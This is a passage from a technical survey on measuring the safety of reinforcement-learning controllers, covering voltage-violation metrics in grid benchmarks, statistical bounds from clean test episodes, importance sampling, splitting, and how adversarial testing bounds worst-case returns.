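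The measure also gets stricter as the network grows. Suppose every bus is out of range 1% of the time, independently of the others. The controllable rate is then 72% with 33 buses, 24% with 141 and 4% with 322, although each customer receives the same quality of supply. Real voltages at neighbouring buses rise and fall together, which reduces the effect, but comparisons of controllable rates across networks still need care.

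The training reward in MAPDN averages the penalty over all buses, whereas the controllable rate depends on the worst bus at each step. This mismatch may help explain why the shape of the penalty matters so much. On the 322-bus network, IDDPG had a controllable rate of 36.7% with the absolute penalty and 65.9% with the squared one, which puts more weight on the buses furthest from nominal voltage. Five of the seven algorithms did better with the squared penalty on this network, two of them by less than a percentage point, and MADDPG did clearly worse. Wang and colleagues instead suggest that the squared penalty helps because its gentler slope makes it easier for many controllers to adapt to one another.

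Later work also uses the benchmark. *Temporal Prototype-Aware Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (2024) reports the controllable rate, defined the same way, on the two larger networks. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the environment to test whether groups of controllers cope with disturbances. *Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control* (2024) has the most informative results. It plots the controllable rate beside the out-of-range share and separate measures of voltage drop and voltage rise, which together show how often, how widely and in which direction voltages left the allowed range.

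### One name for several counts

Recent voltage studies differ in the allowed range, the length of a step and the quantity they call a rate.

*PowerZooJax* (2026), a collection of simulated power system tasks, uses the same voltage range as Amiri, 0.94 to 1.06 pu, but with half-hour steps on a network of 33 buses. Its "per-step rate" is the average number of buses out of range at a step, so it can be as high as 33. Amiri's "per-step violation rate" is the share of steps with at least one bus out of range. A value of 0.5 in Amiri means that half of all steps had a violation, while in *PowerZooJax* it could mean one bus was out of range at half the steps or several were out of range at fewer steps.

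The per-step rate can't show whether the policy met Amiri's budget of 50 on average, because the cost counts every bus that is out of range at each step. With RADAR, 5.6% of the voltage steps under attack were unsafe, which is about 16 steps in a 288-step day. If one bus was out of range at each of those steps, the mean total cost was 16, well within the budget. If all fourteen were, it was 226.

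Violation rates from different benchmarks are hard to compare because the benchmarks allow different voltage ranges. A bus that stays at 0.945 pu all day is in range for Amiri and *PowerZooJax* but out of range at every step for Wang and colleagues. A graded cost, which grows with the size of the violation, is less sensitive to the choice of range. Su and colleagues describe one that sums, over all buses, the amount by which each bus's voltage deviation from nominal exceeds 0.05 pu. The bus at 0.945 pu adds 0.005 to this cost and a bus at 0.85 pu adds 0.1, whereas each would add 1 to a count.

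*HetGPS* (2026), a paper on electric vehicle charging, calculates a separate rate for each bus and includes near misses, meaning voltages within 0.01 pu of the limit. The training program raises a bus's penalty when its rate exceeds 1%. An episode has 24 steps, so a single event gives a rate of 4.2%, and the 1% threshold is effectively a target of no violations or near misses. The rate is used only to adjust training, and treating it as a test result would overestimate the number of real violations.

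*Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility* (2026), another study of electric vehicles, illustrates the problem with relative improvements. It trains charging stations that can each observe only part of the network. Over 100 episodes, the proposed controller had about 45% fewer voltage violations than the other methods, up to 10.7% lower energy cost and up to 35% less unmet charging demand. Over a representative day, it kept almost all downstream buses above 0.95 pu, while the other methods often let voltage fall too low, especially at buses 14 to 33.

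The meaning of a 45% reduction in violations depends on what is counted. If the count includes every out-of-range bus at every step, each bad step might have 11 buses out of range instead of 20, with no change in the controllable rate. If it includes each step with any bus out of range, the controllable rate could have risen from 80% to 89%. When low-voltage violations are concentrated at the far end of a line, an average over all buses also understates how poor the supply is for the customers there.

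*A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) advises reading average deviation from nominal together with the violation rate, because a controller can avoid unnecessary corrections by leaving voltages away from nominal but within the safe range. For example, a bus that stays at 1.04 pu all day has an average deviation of 0.04 pu and no violations. A bus at 0.93 pu for a tenth of the day and at nominal otherwise has an average deviation of only 0.007 pu, but a violation rate of 10%.

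The return in Amiri's voltage task has the same limitation, because its reward also depends only on the distance from nominal. In *PowerZooJax* the reward is minus the energy lost in the lines, so the return contains no direct information about voltage.

In the human–AI study, a person can correct an unsafe action during training before the grid carries it out, and the violation rate is based on the actions after any correction. As the paper acknowledges, a low rate therefore shows that training was safer but does not establish that the learned policy would be safe on its own.

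### Dips between readings

A voltage dip can begin and end between two readings. With readings every five minutes, a 1.5-second dip that starts at a random moment has a 1.5/300, or 0.5%, chance of being in progress when a reading is taken. The chance is 0.8% with readings every three minutes and less than 0.1% with readings every half hour.

Missing most of the dips between readings hardly affects the long-run share of time out of range, because each dip that a reading catches counts as a full step. But it greatly affects the any-violation rate. If a bus has ten of these dips every day, its true any-violation rate is 100%, but five-minute readings would catch at least one dip on only about 5% of days. On nearly all the other days, the lowest recorded voltage would be wrong.

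Averaging the voltage instead of sampling it still misses short drops. If the voltage falls to half its nominal value for 1.5 seconds, the five-minute average drops by only 0.0025 pu, which is far too little to break any of the limits in these benchmarks.

At each simulation step, MAPDN solves for the steady state, the set of voltages at which the network settles. It does not model the transition from one steady state to the next, so even running the calculation every second would not reveal a voltage dip after a short circuit.

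The input data can also be coarser than the time step. Wang and colleagues interpolated 15-minute electricity demand data to three-minute steps. The data therefore contain no two-minute surges in demand, except any produced by random noise the simulator adds. The three-minute step gives the controller more opportunities to act, but it doesn't make the test five times as demanding.

Step length also affects the comparison between controllers. In droop control, each inverter follows a simple rule, adjusting its reactive power according to the voltage at its own bus. Droop control had a controllable rate of 100% on the two smaller networks and 99.4% on the largest, higher than any learned controller. Wang and colleagues point out that it relies on a fast control loop inside the inverter, so it can react much more often than once per step. Part of its advantage may come from that speed.

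### Recovery limits after a fault

Emergency voltage control deals with the seconds after a short circuit, which five-minute steps are too coarse to capture. The fault pulls voltages down sharply, and no controller can prevent the first drop. A fixed limit of 0.95 pu would count that drop as a violation for every controller, so the relevant measure is how quickly the voltage recovers.

Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control*, use a standard for transmission networks in which the lowest acceptable voltage rises with time. After the protection equipment has cleared the fault, the voltage must return to at least

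- 0.8 pu within 0.33 seconds,
- 0.9 pu within 0.5 seconds,
- 0.95 pu within 1.5 seconds.

Under these limits, which of two buses is safer can depend on whether violations are measured by depth or duration. In a hypothetical example, bus X recovers to 0.92 pu within 0.3 seconds and then stays at 0.94 pu, while bus Y stays at 0.75 pu for 0.45 seconds and then jumps to 1.0 pu. Over the first ten seconds, X is in violation for 8.5 seconds but falls short of its limit by 0.01 pu. Y is in violation for 0.12 seconds but falls short by 0.05 pu. Y is therefore safer by total time in violation but less safe by largest shortfall.

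Vu and colleagues' controller restores the voltage by *load shedding*, or disconnecting some consumers. It can shed up to 20% of the load at a bus at each step. They trained it on a simulated 39-bus network with short circuits of up to 0.28 seconds at three locations. In one test, with a 0.15-second fault at bus 4, a controller trained without specific safety measures failed to bring three buses back to 0.9 pu within half a second, and two of them also missed the 1.5-second limit. Controllers trained with either of two safety methods, one based on an adjustable penalty and the other on a penalty that grows steeply near the limits, restored the voltages at all four monitored buses as required.

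A voltage violation rate does not count the consumers who lost their supply. Disconnecting more of them usually makes it easier to restore the voltage, so the amount of load shed should be reported with the rate. Vu and colleagues include load shed in the reward.

Their mathematical safety condition also protects almost exclusively against low voltage. Its function uses the recovery limits as lower bounds, but gives an upper bound of 1.5 pu at all times, far above the 1.05 or 1.06 pu in the other benchmarks. A policy could satisfy the condition with voltages that those benchmarks would count as severe violations. The condition also applies to an average, although the rule that adjusts the penalty is stricter and doubles the penalty after any violation in the simulated episodes.

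### A share of time and an outer limit

A requirement can combine a violation rate with a worst case. Suppose a grid operator requires at least 95% of a bus's five-minute readings each day to be within 5% of nominal, and all of them to be within 10%. One bus is at 0.94 pu for 14 of its 288 readings and at nominal otherwise. It passes, because its violation rate is 4.9% and every reading is within 10% of nominal. Another bus is at 0.88 pu for one reading and at nominal otherwise. Its violation rate is only 0.3%, but it fails because that reading is 12% below nominal.

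Without the outer limit, excursions of any depth would be allowed as long as they were rare, and a shallow excursion could be permanent if the share of time were not also limited.

The operator must also apply the first condition to each bus separately. On the 322-bus network, 2.3% of all readings under MADDPG-L1 were out of range, which would easily satisfy a 95% rule applied to the network as a whole. But the figure would be about the same if seven buses were out of range all day and the rest never were.

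### How quickly harm occurs

Suppose another car of the same width drives alongside in the next lane, also centred in its lane. With the lane and line widths used above, the gap between the two cars is 1.35 m. If one drifts sideways towards the other at 1 metre per second, its tyre passes the outer edge of the line after 0.75 seconds and the cars touch after 1.35 seconds. The centre of the drifting car would reach Amiri's limit after 1.5 seconds, so the first step counted as unsafe would come after the collision.

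At 130 km/h, the same heading error of 0.05 rad moves the car sideways at 1.8 metres per second, and the collision comes only a third of a second after the tyre crosses the line. In traffic, a budget of half a second outside the lane is therefore too long, even if counting starts when the tyre crosses. The share of drives with any crossing and the greatest distance past the line are more useful measures.

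Small voltage excursions leave more time for correction. Wang and colleagues chose voltage control in distribution networks as a test problem partly because it has a relatively large tolerance and less severe consequences when a controller misses the limits. For a bus at 0.94 pu, minutes out of range are a reasonable measure because the harm typically grows with time spent at that voltage.

The time a bus may spend below its normal range shrinks as the voltage falls. Under the recovery limits that Vu and colleagues use, a bus may stay below 0.95 pu for 1.5 seconds after a fault clears, below 0.9 pu for half a second and below 0.8 pu for a third of a second. A count that weights every out-of-range reading equally can't represent such limits, but a record of the longest continuous time below each of several voltages can, provided that the simulator models the seconds after a fault.

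## Estimating rates and minima from test episodes

The error in a measured violation rate depends mainly on how many violations occurred in the test. If none occurred, the measured rate is 0% however short the test was, so readers need an upper bound on the true rate to interpret it. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticizes some studies for publishing failure rates without any indicator of statistical validity.

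### Tests without a violation

Let p be a policy's true any-violation rate. If the episodes are independent, the chance that all n stay within the limit is (1 − p)ⁿ. A policy with a 1% rate has a 37% chance of completing 100 episodes without a violation, so a clean test of that length can't rule out a 1% rate. With a 5% rate, the chance is only 0.6%.

By convention, a bound at 95% confidence excludes every rate at which a clean test would have a probability below 5%. The highest rate that remains solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

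upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For long tests, the bound is close to 3/n. The table gives it in physical terms for the two example tasks, where an episode is a ten-second drive or one day of grid operation.

| Clean episodes | Upper bound on p | Driving time | Drives with a departure, per hour | Grid time | Days with a violation, per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 13.9% | 3 minutes | 50 | 20 days | 51 |
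| 100 | 2.95% | 17 minutes | 11 | 100 days | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 2.8 hours | 1.1 | 2.7 years | 1.1 |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 8.3 hours | 0.36 | 8.2 years | 0.37 |

A hundred drives without a departure amount to only 17 minutes on the road and are compatible with about 11 departures an hour. Showing that departures occur in fewer than 0.1% of drives takes 2,995 clean drives, and even that result is compatible with a departure about every three hours.

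The 95% refers to the testing procedure. If people test many policies this way, the true rate will exceed the bound in at most 5% of the tests. The probability that a particular policy's true rate is below its bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on what was known about the policy beforehand. The bound holds only for the test conditions, including the starting states and any adversary.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) follows a common protocol of three training runs with 20 test episodes each. Its method learns from recorded data instead of trial and error. On 10 of 26 tasks, the method has a mean cost of 0.00 with a standard deviation of 0.00 across the runs. For any one of the policies behind these results, 20 episodes without a violation are still consistent with a violation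 rate of up to 13.9%, and rounding could hide an unsafe step or two. The test is still long enough for some comparisons. On one of the ten tasks, a hopping robot with a speed limit, four of the baselines had mean costs of 11 to 15 times the cost limit.

Choosing a policy because its test was clean invalidates the bound. If a laboratory trains 50 policies that all have a true rate of 3% and tests each for 100 episodes, two or three will probably have a clean test. A bound of 2.95% published for one of those policies would be wrong. Testing the chosen policy again on new episodes avoids this.

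### Intervals for non-zero counts

When k of n episodes contain a violation, the same reasoning gives a limit on each side. The chance of exactly j violations is

Pr(X = j) = (n choose j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

The upper limit is the rate p at which k or fewer violations would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower limit is the rate at which k or more would have that probability. This is called the exact or Clopper–Pearson interval. The table compares this interval for 100 episodes with the one from the textbook formula, which is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

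| Violations in 100 episodes | Exact 95% interval | Textbook formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% to 3.6% | 0% to 0% |
| 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% | −0.95% to 2.95% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 7.0% | −0.7% to 4.7% |
| 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% | 0.7% to 9.3% |
| 10 | 4.9% to 17.6% | 4.1% to 15.9% |

The textbook formula fails for small violation counts, which are usual in safety tests. It gives a zero-width interval when there are no violations and a negative lower limit when there are one or two. The exact upper limit for zero violations is 3.6% here, compared with 2.95% in the previous table, because the two-sided interval allows 2.5% for error on each side, while the earlier bound puts the whole 5% on one side.

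These intervals are wide enough that many observed differences between policies could be due to chance. For example, if one policy has 2 violations in 100 episodes and another has 8, their observed rates differ by a factor of four. If both had the same true rate, ten violations would still split at least this unevenly about one time in ten.

Counting steps instead of episodes does not solve the problem, because unsafe steps come in clusters. Policy B from the earlier comparison stays in its lane in nine drives out of ten and spends 100 consecutive steps outside it in the tenth. A test of 100 drives has 20,000 steps, of which typically 1,000 are unsafe. Treating the steps as independent gives an interval of 4.7% to 5.3% for the unsafe-step rate, which is too narrow because all the unsafe steps come from only ten bad drives. The exact interval for the share of drives that are bad is 4.9% to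 17.6%. Since half the steps in each bad drive are unsafe, the unsafe-step rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 8.8%.

### The lowest return in a test

As noted earlier, minima from tests of different lengths aren't comparable, because the lowest return tends to fall as the number of episodes N grows. If returns follow a normal distribution, the minimum lies on average 1.5 standard deviations below the mean for N = 10, 2.5 for N = 100 and 3.2 for N = 1,000. Returns in the two example tasks can't be exactly normal because they can't exceed 0, and a few very bad episodes usually stretch the lower end. With an exponential distribution of losses, the minimum falls much faster:

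| Episodes | Average depth of the minimum, normal returns | Average depth, exponential losses | Future episodes below the minimum, at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.5 standard deviations | 1.9 | at most 25.9% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.2 | at most 2.95% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 6.5 | at most 0.30% |

Even when two policies are tested for the same number of episodes, that number can determine which ranks higher. Suppose policy S has a mean return of −50 with a standard deviation of 10, and policy T has a mean of −40 with a standard deviation of 15, both normally distributed. With ten episodes each, the average minimum is −65 for S and −63 for T, so T looks slightly better. With 100 episodes each, it is −75 for S and −78 for T, and with 1,000, S leads by six points.

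The last column of the table holds for any distribution of returns. The chance that 100 test episodes all miss the lowest-return 2.95% of the episodes a policy could produce is 0.9705¹⁰⁰, or 5%. If at least one test episode falls in this group, the observed minimum does too, and at most 2.95% of future episodes can fall below it. The calculation is the same as for a clean test, with "lower than the observed minimum" replacing "violation".

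Later episodes can therefore have lower returns than the minimum observed in a test. After a test of 100 episodes, the chance of an even lower minimum is one half in a second test of 100 episodes and 91% over the next 1,000 episodes. The test also gives no limit on how much lower those returns could be. If a car drives off the road once in 200 drives, a test of 100 drives has a 61% chance of including no such drive.

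Averaging the minima of several training runs usually gives a higher figure than taking the lowest return across all of them. Amiri takes the lowest of 100 returns for each of five training runs and averages the five. If all five policies had the same normal distribution of returns, this average would lie about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of all 500 returns would lie about 3.0 below it. A paper could describe either figure as "worst-case return over five runs of 100 episodes".

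### The error of a tail estimate

Tail cost has a similar weakness. Tetteh and Fleming generate a new hazard layout for each of their 100 episodes, so each policy's tail cost depends on only ten layouts.

For example, the policy that has a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten and zero in the others has a true tail cost of 100. A test of 100 episodes contains ten bad episodes on average. If it contains only nine, the ten highest-cost episodes include a zero and the estimate drops to 90, but if it contains eleven or more, the estimate is still 100. The estimate is therefore too low in 45% of tests and never too high, and it averages 88. In 6% of tests it is 50 or less. For any cost distribution, the expected value of this estimate is never above the true tail cost, though the bias shrinks as the test gets longer.

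For costs that vary smoothly, an approximate standard error is

√{ [s² + (1 − α)(T − q)²] / (αn) }

where T is the tail cost, q is the cost at which the worst share α begins, and s² is the variance of the costs within that share. Suppose the costs have an exponential distribution with a mean of 10. The tail cost for the worst tenth is then 33. With 100 episodes, the standard error is 1.0 for the mean and 4.4 for the tail cost, so it takes about 19 times as many episodes to measure the tail cost to within the same number of cost units.

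A formula based on observed costs can't account for a kind of bad episode that the test missed. If 100 lane drives have no violations, the estimated tail cost is 0. But up to 2.95% of drives could still contain violations, each costing as much as 200. The mean cost could then be 5.9, within the budget of 10, but the tail cost could be 59. Showing that the tail cost is within budget, without assuming anything about a drive's cost beyond the maximum of 200, takes 598 drives with no violations. In the voltage task, a day can cost up to 4,032, so even after 100 days with no violations the mean could be as high as 119, well over the budget of 50.

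### Episodes nested in training runs

All these calculations assume independent episodes, and whether that is reasonable depends on the claim. Suppose a method is trained five times and each policy is tested for 100 episodes. Four policies never leave the lane, and the fifth leaves it in half of its episodes. The overall rate is 50 out of 500, or 10%, and the exact interval for 500 independent trials is 7.5% to 13.0%.

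That interval would be badly wrong for the method as a whole, which apparently produces either safe policies or very unsafe ones. One of the five policies was unsafe, which gives an exact interval of 0.5% to 72% for how often the method produces an unsafe policy.

Survey statisticians meet the same problem when they interview several people per household. With K training runs and m episodes per run, the number of independent episodes that would give the same precision is about

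mK / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two episodes from the same training run. It is 0 if every run yields an equally safe policy, and 1 if each policy either always or never violates the limit. If one run in five yields a policy that violates the limit in half its episodes and the others yield policies that never do, ρ is 0.44, and the 500 episodes give as much information as 11 independent ones. Testing each of the five policies for 10,000 episodes would leave this effective sample size at 11. Spreading the 500 episodes over fifty training runs, ten per run, would raise it to 100.

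Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) report results in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* that show how large this effect can be. In their version of lane keeping, a simple vehicle earns reward for following a path that swings 2.5 m to either side, but must stay within 1.8 m of the centre. They trained each method ten times and tested every policy for 1,000 episodes. The table adds the interval calculated as if all 10,000 episodes were independent. The last column averages the middle half of the ten runs so that one or two extreme runs don't dominate.

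| Method | Safe episodes, all runs together | 95% interval if episodes were independent | Middle half of the runs, with 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 29.1% to 30.9% | 16.7% (0% to 66.7%) |
| CPO | 64.2% | 63.3% to 65.1% | 73.7% (32.5% to 99.6%) |
| MPS | 97.8% | 97.5% to 98.1% | 97.8% (97.5% to 98.2%) |

For SAC-Lagrangian and CPO, the intervals based on runs are more than 35 times as wide as those based on episodes. CPO probably keeps more episodes safe than SAC-Lagrangian, but this is far less certain than one would expect from 10,000 episodes. CPO's worst violation, however, was 77 m, compared with 1 m for SAC-Lagrangian. For MPS, which has a built-in recovery manoeuvre, the two intervals are nearly the same because all ten runs behaved alike. Pooling episodes therefore does little harm when the runs behave alike, but checking whether they do requires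 the results for each run.

Five policies with 100 clean episodes each support a bound of 2.95% for each policy. The formula gives 0.6% for all 500 episodes pooled, but the tests don't support that bound for the method as a whole. To bound how often training produces a policy with a hidden defect that any test would reveal, n is 5 and the bound is 45%. With the three runs that Keswani and colleagues use, it is 63%. An engineer who has already chosen one policy to deploy needs only the bound from that policy's own test episodes.

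Episodes can also repeat one another within a run. If the policy and the simulator are deterministic, restarting from the same state reproduces the same episode. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a set of 52 scenarios, only 4 of which were distinct. The other 48 differed from these only in objects that did not affect how the car should drive.

### Importance sampling

Plain random testing needs a very large number of episodes to measure the rate of rare violations. If the true rate is p and the test runs n episodes, the standard error of the measured rate, as a fraction of p, is √[(1 − p)/(np)]. Measuring a rate of 0.1% with a standard error of a tenth of its value therefore takes about 100,000 episodes. That is 278 hours of driving in 10-second episodes, or 274 years of grid operation in one-day episodes.

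*Importance sampling* runs dangerous conditions more often than they occur in practice and then corrects for it. Each episode gets a weight w, the frequency of its conditions in practice divided by their frequency in the test. With vᵢ = 1 if episode i contains a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

p̂ = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / n

Suppose strong gusts occur in 1% of drives, and the car leaves its lane in 10% of those drives and never in the others. The true rate of lane departure is then 0.1% of drives.

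| Condition | Share of drives in practice | Share of drives in the test | Weight | Chance of a violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong gust | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 10% |
| Calm | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0% |

In 1,000 test drives, about 500 have a strong gust and about 50 of these end in a violation. The estimate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.1%, with a standard error of 14% of its value. Plain testing would need about 53,000 drives for the same precision.

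The gain disappears if the designer is wrong about where failures happen. Suppose the car also leaves its lane in one calm drive in 1,000, so the true rate is 0.2%. In 61% of tests, none of the 500 calm drives fails, and the estimate is about 0.1%. A single calm failure adds 0.2 percentage points because of its large weight. The estimate is still right on average, but it is usually too low and occasionally much too high. Its standard error is the same as in plain testing.

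*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) derives the best way to choose test conditions when the same condition only sometimes leads to failure. Each condition should appear in proportion to its frequency in practice times the square root of its failure probability. In the example with failures in calm conditions, strong gusts would appear in only 9% of drives, and the test would need about 40% fewer drives than plain testing. Large reductions are possible only when most failures come from conditions that are rare in practice.

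The exact binomial interval doesn't apply to weighted episodes. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) points to concentration inequalities and proposes an estimator with such a guarantee. These inequalities limit the error for any distribution and any number of samples. The best-known one, Hoeffding's, depends on the largest possible weight. For the 1,000 drives above, it gives a margin of 7.7 percentage points if calm drives can fail, which is too wide to be useful for a rate near 0.1%. If the tester can prove that calm drives never fail, the largest weight that matters is 0.02 and the margin falls to 0.08 percentage points.

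### Splitting a rare event into stages

Another approach estimates a rare event as a chain of more common ones. *Splitting*, or *subset simulation* in one of its forms, would write the chance of a lane departure as

Pr(offset > 1.5 m) = Pr(> 0.5 m) × Pr(> 1.0 m, given > 0.5 m) × Pr(> 1.5 m, given > 1.0 m)

Offset here means the largest offset in the episode. The tester first runs ordinary episodes and keeps those that pass 0.5 m. The tester then starts new episodes from the states in which the kept ones crossed 0.5 m, or runs new episodes with slightly altered versions of their disturbances. The tester keeps the new episodes that pass 1.0 m and repeats the process.

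If each of the three factors is 0.1, the rate is 0.1%. With 1,000 episodes per stage, the combined standard error is about 16% of the rate, and plain testing would need about 37,000 episodes to match the precision of these 3,000. For a rate of one in a million, six such stages use 6,000 episodes, while plain testing would need more than 18 million for the same precision. These figures assume independent episodes within each stage, but in practice many later episodes descend from the same few early ones, so the real gain is smaller.

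Splitting needs a measure of how close an episode came to failure. The lateral offset provides this in the lane task, but a cost of 0 or 1 doesn't. Splitting can also miss failures that give no warning. If the policy sometimes steers off the road abruptly from the exact centre of the lane, the episodes that the first stage keeps may be no more likely to fail than those it discards.

*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines such stages with importance sampling. It reports accurate estimates for failure probabilities from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, and the combination's advantage over two existing methods grew as failures became rarer.

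### Learning where failures occur

Both techniques need some idea of which conditions are dangerous. Uesato and colleagues proposed learning this from the policy's own training history. They tested five simulated humanoids, each trained for 300,000 episodes, and the median one fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would take more than 300,000 further episodes, longer than training itself, to have a 95% chance of producing even one fall. But earlier versions of the policy fell far more often, and the training program had already recorded when those falls happened.

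A network trained on these records predicts the probability of failure from the starting conditions. To estimate the final policy's failure rate, the program draws starting conditions at random and accepts each with a probability that rises with the predicted risk. It then runs the policy from the accepted conditions and weights each result to correct for this selection. The network only needs to predict the relative risk of different starting conditions correctly, even if its predicted failure rates are wrong.

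The target was an estimate within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of attempts. In a driving simulator, where the starting condition was the shape of the track, reaching this target took 750 episodes instead of 11,000, a speed-up of about 14 times. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 instead of 510,000, a speed-up of 34 times.

The same paper reports much larger speed-ups for finding a single failure, 198 times for driving and 3,100 times for the humanoid. Finding a failure, which adversaries also do, is easier than estimating the failure rate because one bad condition is enough, while an estimate has to include all the kinds of failure in the right proportions. The larger speed-ups also exclude training the predictor. The search for a driving failure took 1.1 minutes of computing time instead of 2.7 hours, but including 5 minutes of predictor training reduces the speed-up from about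 147 to 27.

Uesato and colleagues also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid policy. In plain testing, 36 of them never failed, so the results couldn't be used to rank those 36. With the predictor, they quickly found the weak ones and chose a policy more than three times as reliable.

The method depends on the final policy failing in the same kinds of situation as its predecessors. If the predictor rates a dangerous condition as safe, the test rarely includes it, and the estimate is usually too low, as in the example with calm drives. Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain tests in parallel and using their result whenever they contain several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it doesn't help when the failure is too rare for plain testing to find.

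### Driving simulators in 2025 and 2026

*TeraSim* (2025) applied these ideas to a complete driving system, estimating the crash rate of the open-source Autoware Universe in simulated city traffic from about 6,000 episodes. The test took 936 hours on several 36-core machines and found about 4 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the rate for human drivers. A system as safe as a human would need about 2,000 times as much testing to produce the same number of crashes, or more than 200 years on the same machines. The test gave the software perfect information about its surroundings, so the rate excludes crashes that start with a perception error.

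Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck when another vehicle cuts in front of it, with random errors in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. They compared plain testing with two search methods, each given 1,000 training episodes first.

| Method | Test episodes | Episodes with a collision | Time for the test |
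| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain random testing | 2,000 | 0% | 26 hours |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | 4 hours |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | 5.5 hours |

The two methods with non-zero percentages choose errors to cause collisions, so their percentages are not collision rates. Only the plain test gives direct information about the rate, with a bound of 0.15% of cut-ins. To turn the other results into a rate, a tester would have to weight each collision by how likely its errors are in practice.

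Adaptive stress testing, which trains an adversary by reinforcement learning, found collisions that all followed a similar pattern. A rate estimated from them would omit every other way of crashing and would probably be too low. Diffusion-based sampling repeatedly keeps the 30% of error sequences that brought the vehicles closest together and trains a generative model to produce more like them. It found far fewer collisions than adaptive stress testing, but they were more varied and involved much more likely errors. By Warner and colleagues' criterion, the planner was at fault in five of the nine collisions, and in the other four the truck could not have braked hard enough.

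*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that consulted practitioners, describes a subset simulation method that learns a distribution of traffic situations from real data and generates progressively more dangerous ones. The practitioners already used similar techniques, but said that the large number of variables in a traffic situation was a key limitation.

In some systems, the rare event comes from the policy's own random choices rather than from its environment. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, slightly alter a model's weights to make the unwanted behaviour more common, then correct the estimate for the change. Making the behaviour too common destabilises the estimate, so their training procedure balances frequency against stability. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, and compared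 each result with an independent estimate. Few safety tests have such a reference, and without one an estimate that is too low can look precise.

Even a precise estimate from simulated episodes applies only to the simulator. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) estimates crash rates in simulated traffic that imitates recorded human driving. Dangerous events are so rare in the recordings that their simulated frequency may not match the real one. The paper therefore adjusts how often the simulated drivers make each kind of error until the simulated mix of crash types comes closer to accident statistics.

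The adjustment assumes that doubling the frequency of an error doubles the crashes it causes. This is reasonable when one driver's mistake is enough to cause a crash. If a crash happens only when two drivers are inattentive at the same moment, doubling inattention would roughly quadruple such crashes, and the adjusted simulator would give the wrong rate no matter how many episodes the tester ran.

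## Bounding the worst case with adversaries and proofs

Random testing estimates how a policy performs under disturbances drawn from a stated distribution. The worst-case expected return is the minimum over every adversary that the disturbance set allows, and no test can include them all. Testing the policy against one adversary gives an upper bound on this minimum, but a lower bound requires a mathematical proof.

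### The direction of each bound

Let J(π, ξ) be the expected return of policy π under adversary ξ, and let V(π) be its lowest value over the set Ξ of permitted adversaries. For any adversary ξ̂ that a search finds,

V(π) = min over ξ in Ξ of J(π, ξ) ≤ J(π, ξ̂)

If the adversary ξ̂ lowers the expected return to −70, the worst case is −70 or lower, because the minimum is taken over a set of adversaries that includes ξ̂. It is below −70 if that set contains a stronger adversary.

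Amiri trains a new adversary against each finished policy and calls the resulting return "a lower bound on the true worst-case value". It is actually an upper bound, because testing against one adversary can't rule out another permitted attack that would reduce the return further.

The mistake of treating the return under a learned adversary as a lower bound may come from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a paper on attacks against sensor readings. It calls the return under an optimal adversary an absolute lower bound on the policy's return. That is correct, because no other permitted adversary can reduce the return further. But the paper puts "optimal" in quotation marks when the adversary is a neural network, because training may not reach the optimum.

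The figure that Amiri reports isn't J(π, ξ̂) either but, as noted earlier, the lowest of 100 returns under the trained adversary. It differs from the worst case in two ways:

lowest return − V(π) = shortfall − spread

The shortfall, J(π, ξ̂) − V(π), is how much further an optimal adversary would lower the expected return. The spread is the gap between the expected return under attack and the lowest of the 100 returns. Suppose the worst-case expected return is −100 and the trained adversary achieves −70, a shortfall of 30. If returns follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8, the lowest of 100 is about −90 on average, above the worst-case expected return. If the standard deviation is 16, it is about −110, below the worst-case expected return. Readers can't tell which case applies from the reported number alone, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst-case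 expected return.

The mean of the same 100 returns is more useful. With a mean of −70 and a standard deviation of 8, the standard error is 0.8, so J(π, ξ̂), and therefore V(π), is at most −68.7 with 95% confidence. The lowest of the 100 returns instead bounds the lowest possible return from above, because the lowest possible return is the minimum over every episode that can occur.

For costs and violations, the worst case is a maximum, so the directions reverse:

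| Quantity | A tested adversary gives | A proof gives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-case expected return | an upper bound | a lower bound |
| Lowest possible return | an upper bound | a lower bound |
| Highest expected cost | a lower bound | an upper bound |
| Highest violation rate | a lower bound | an upper bound |

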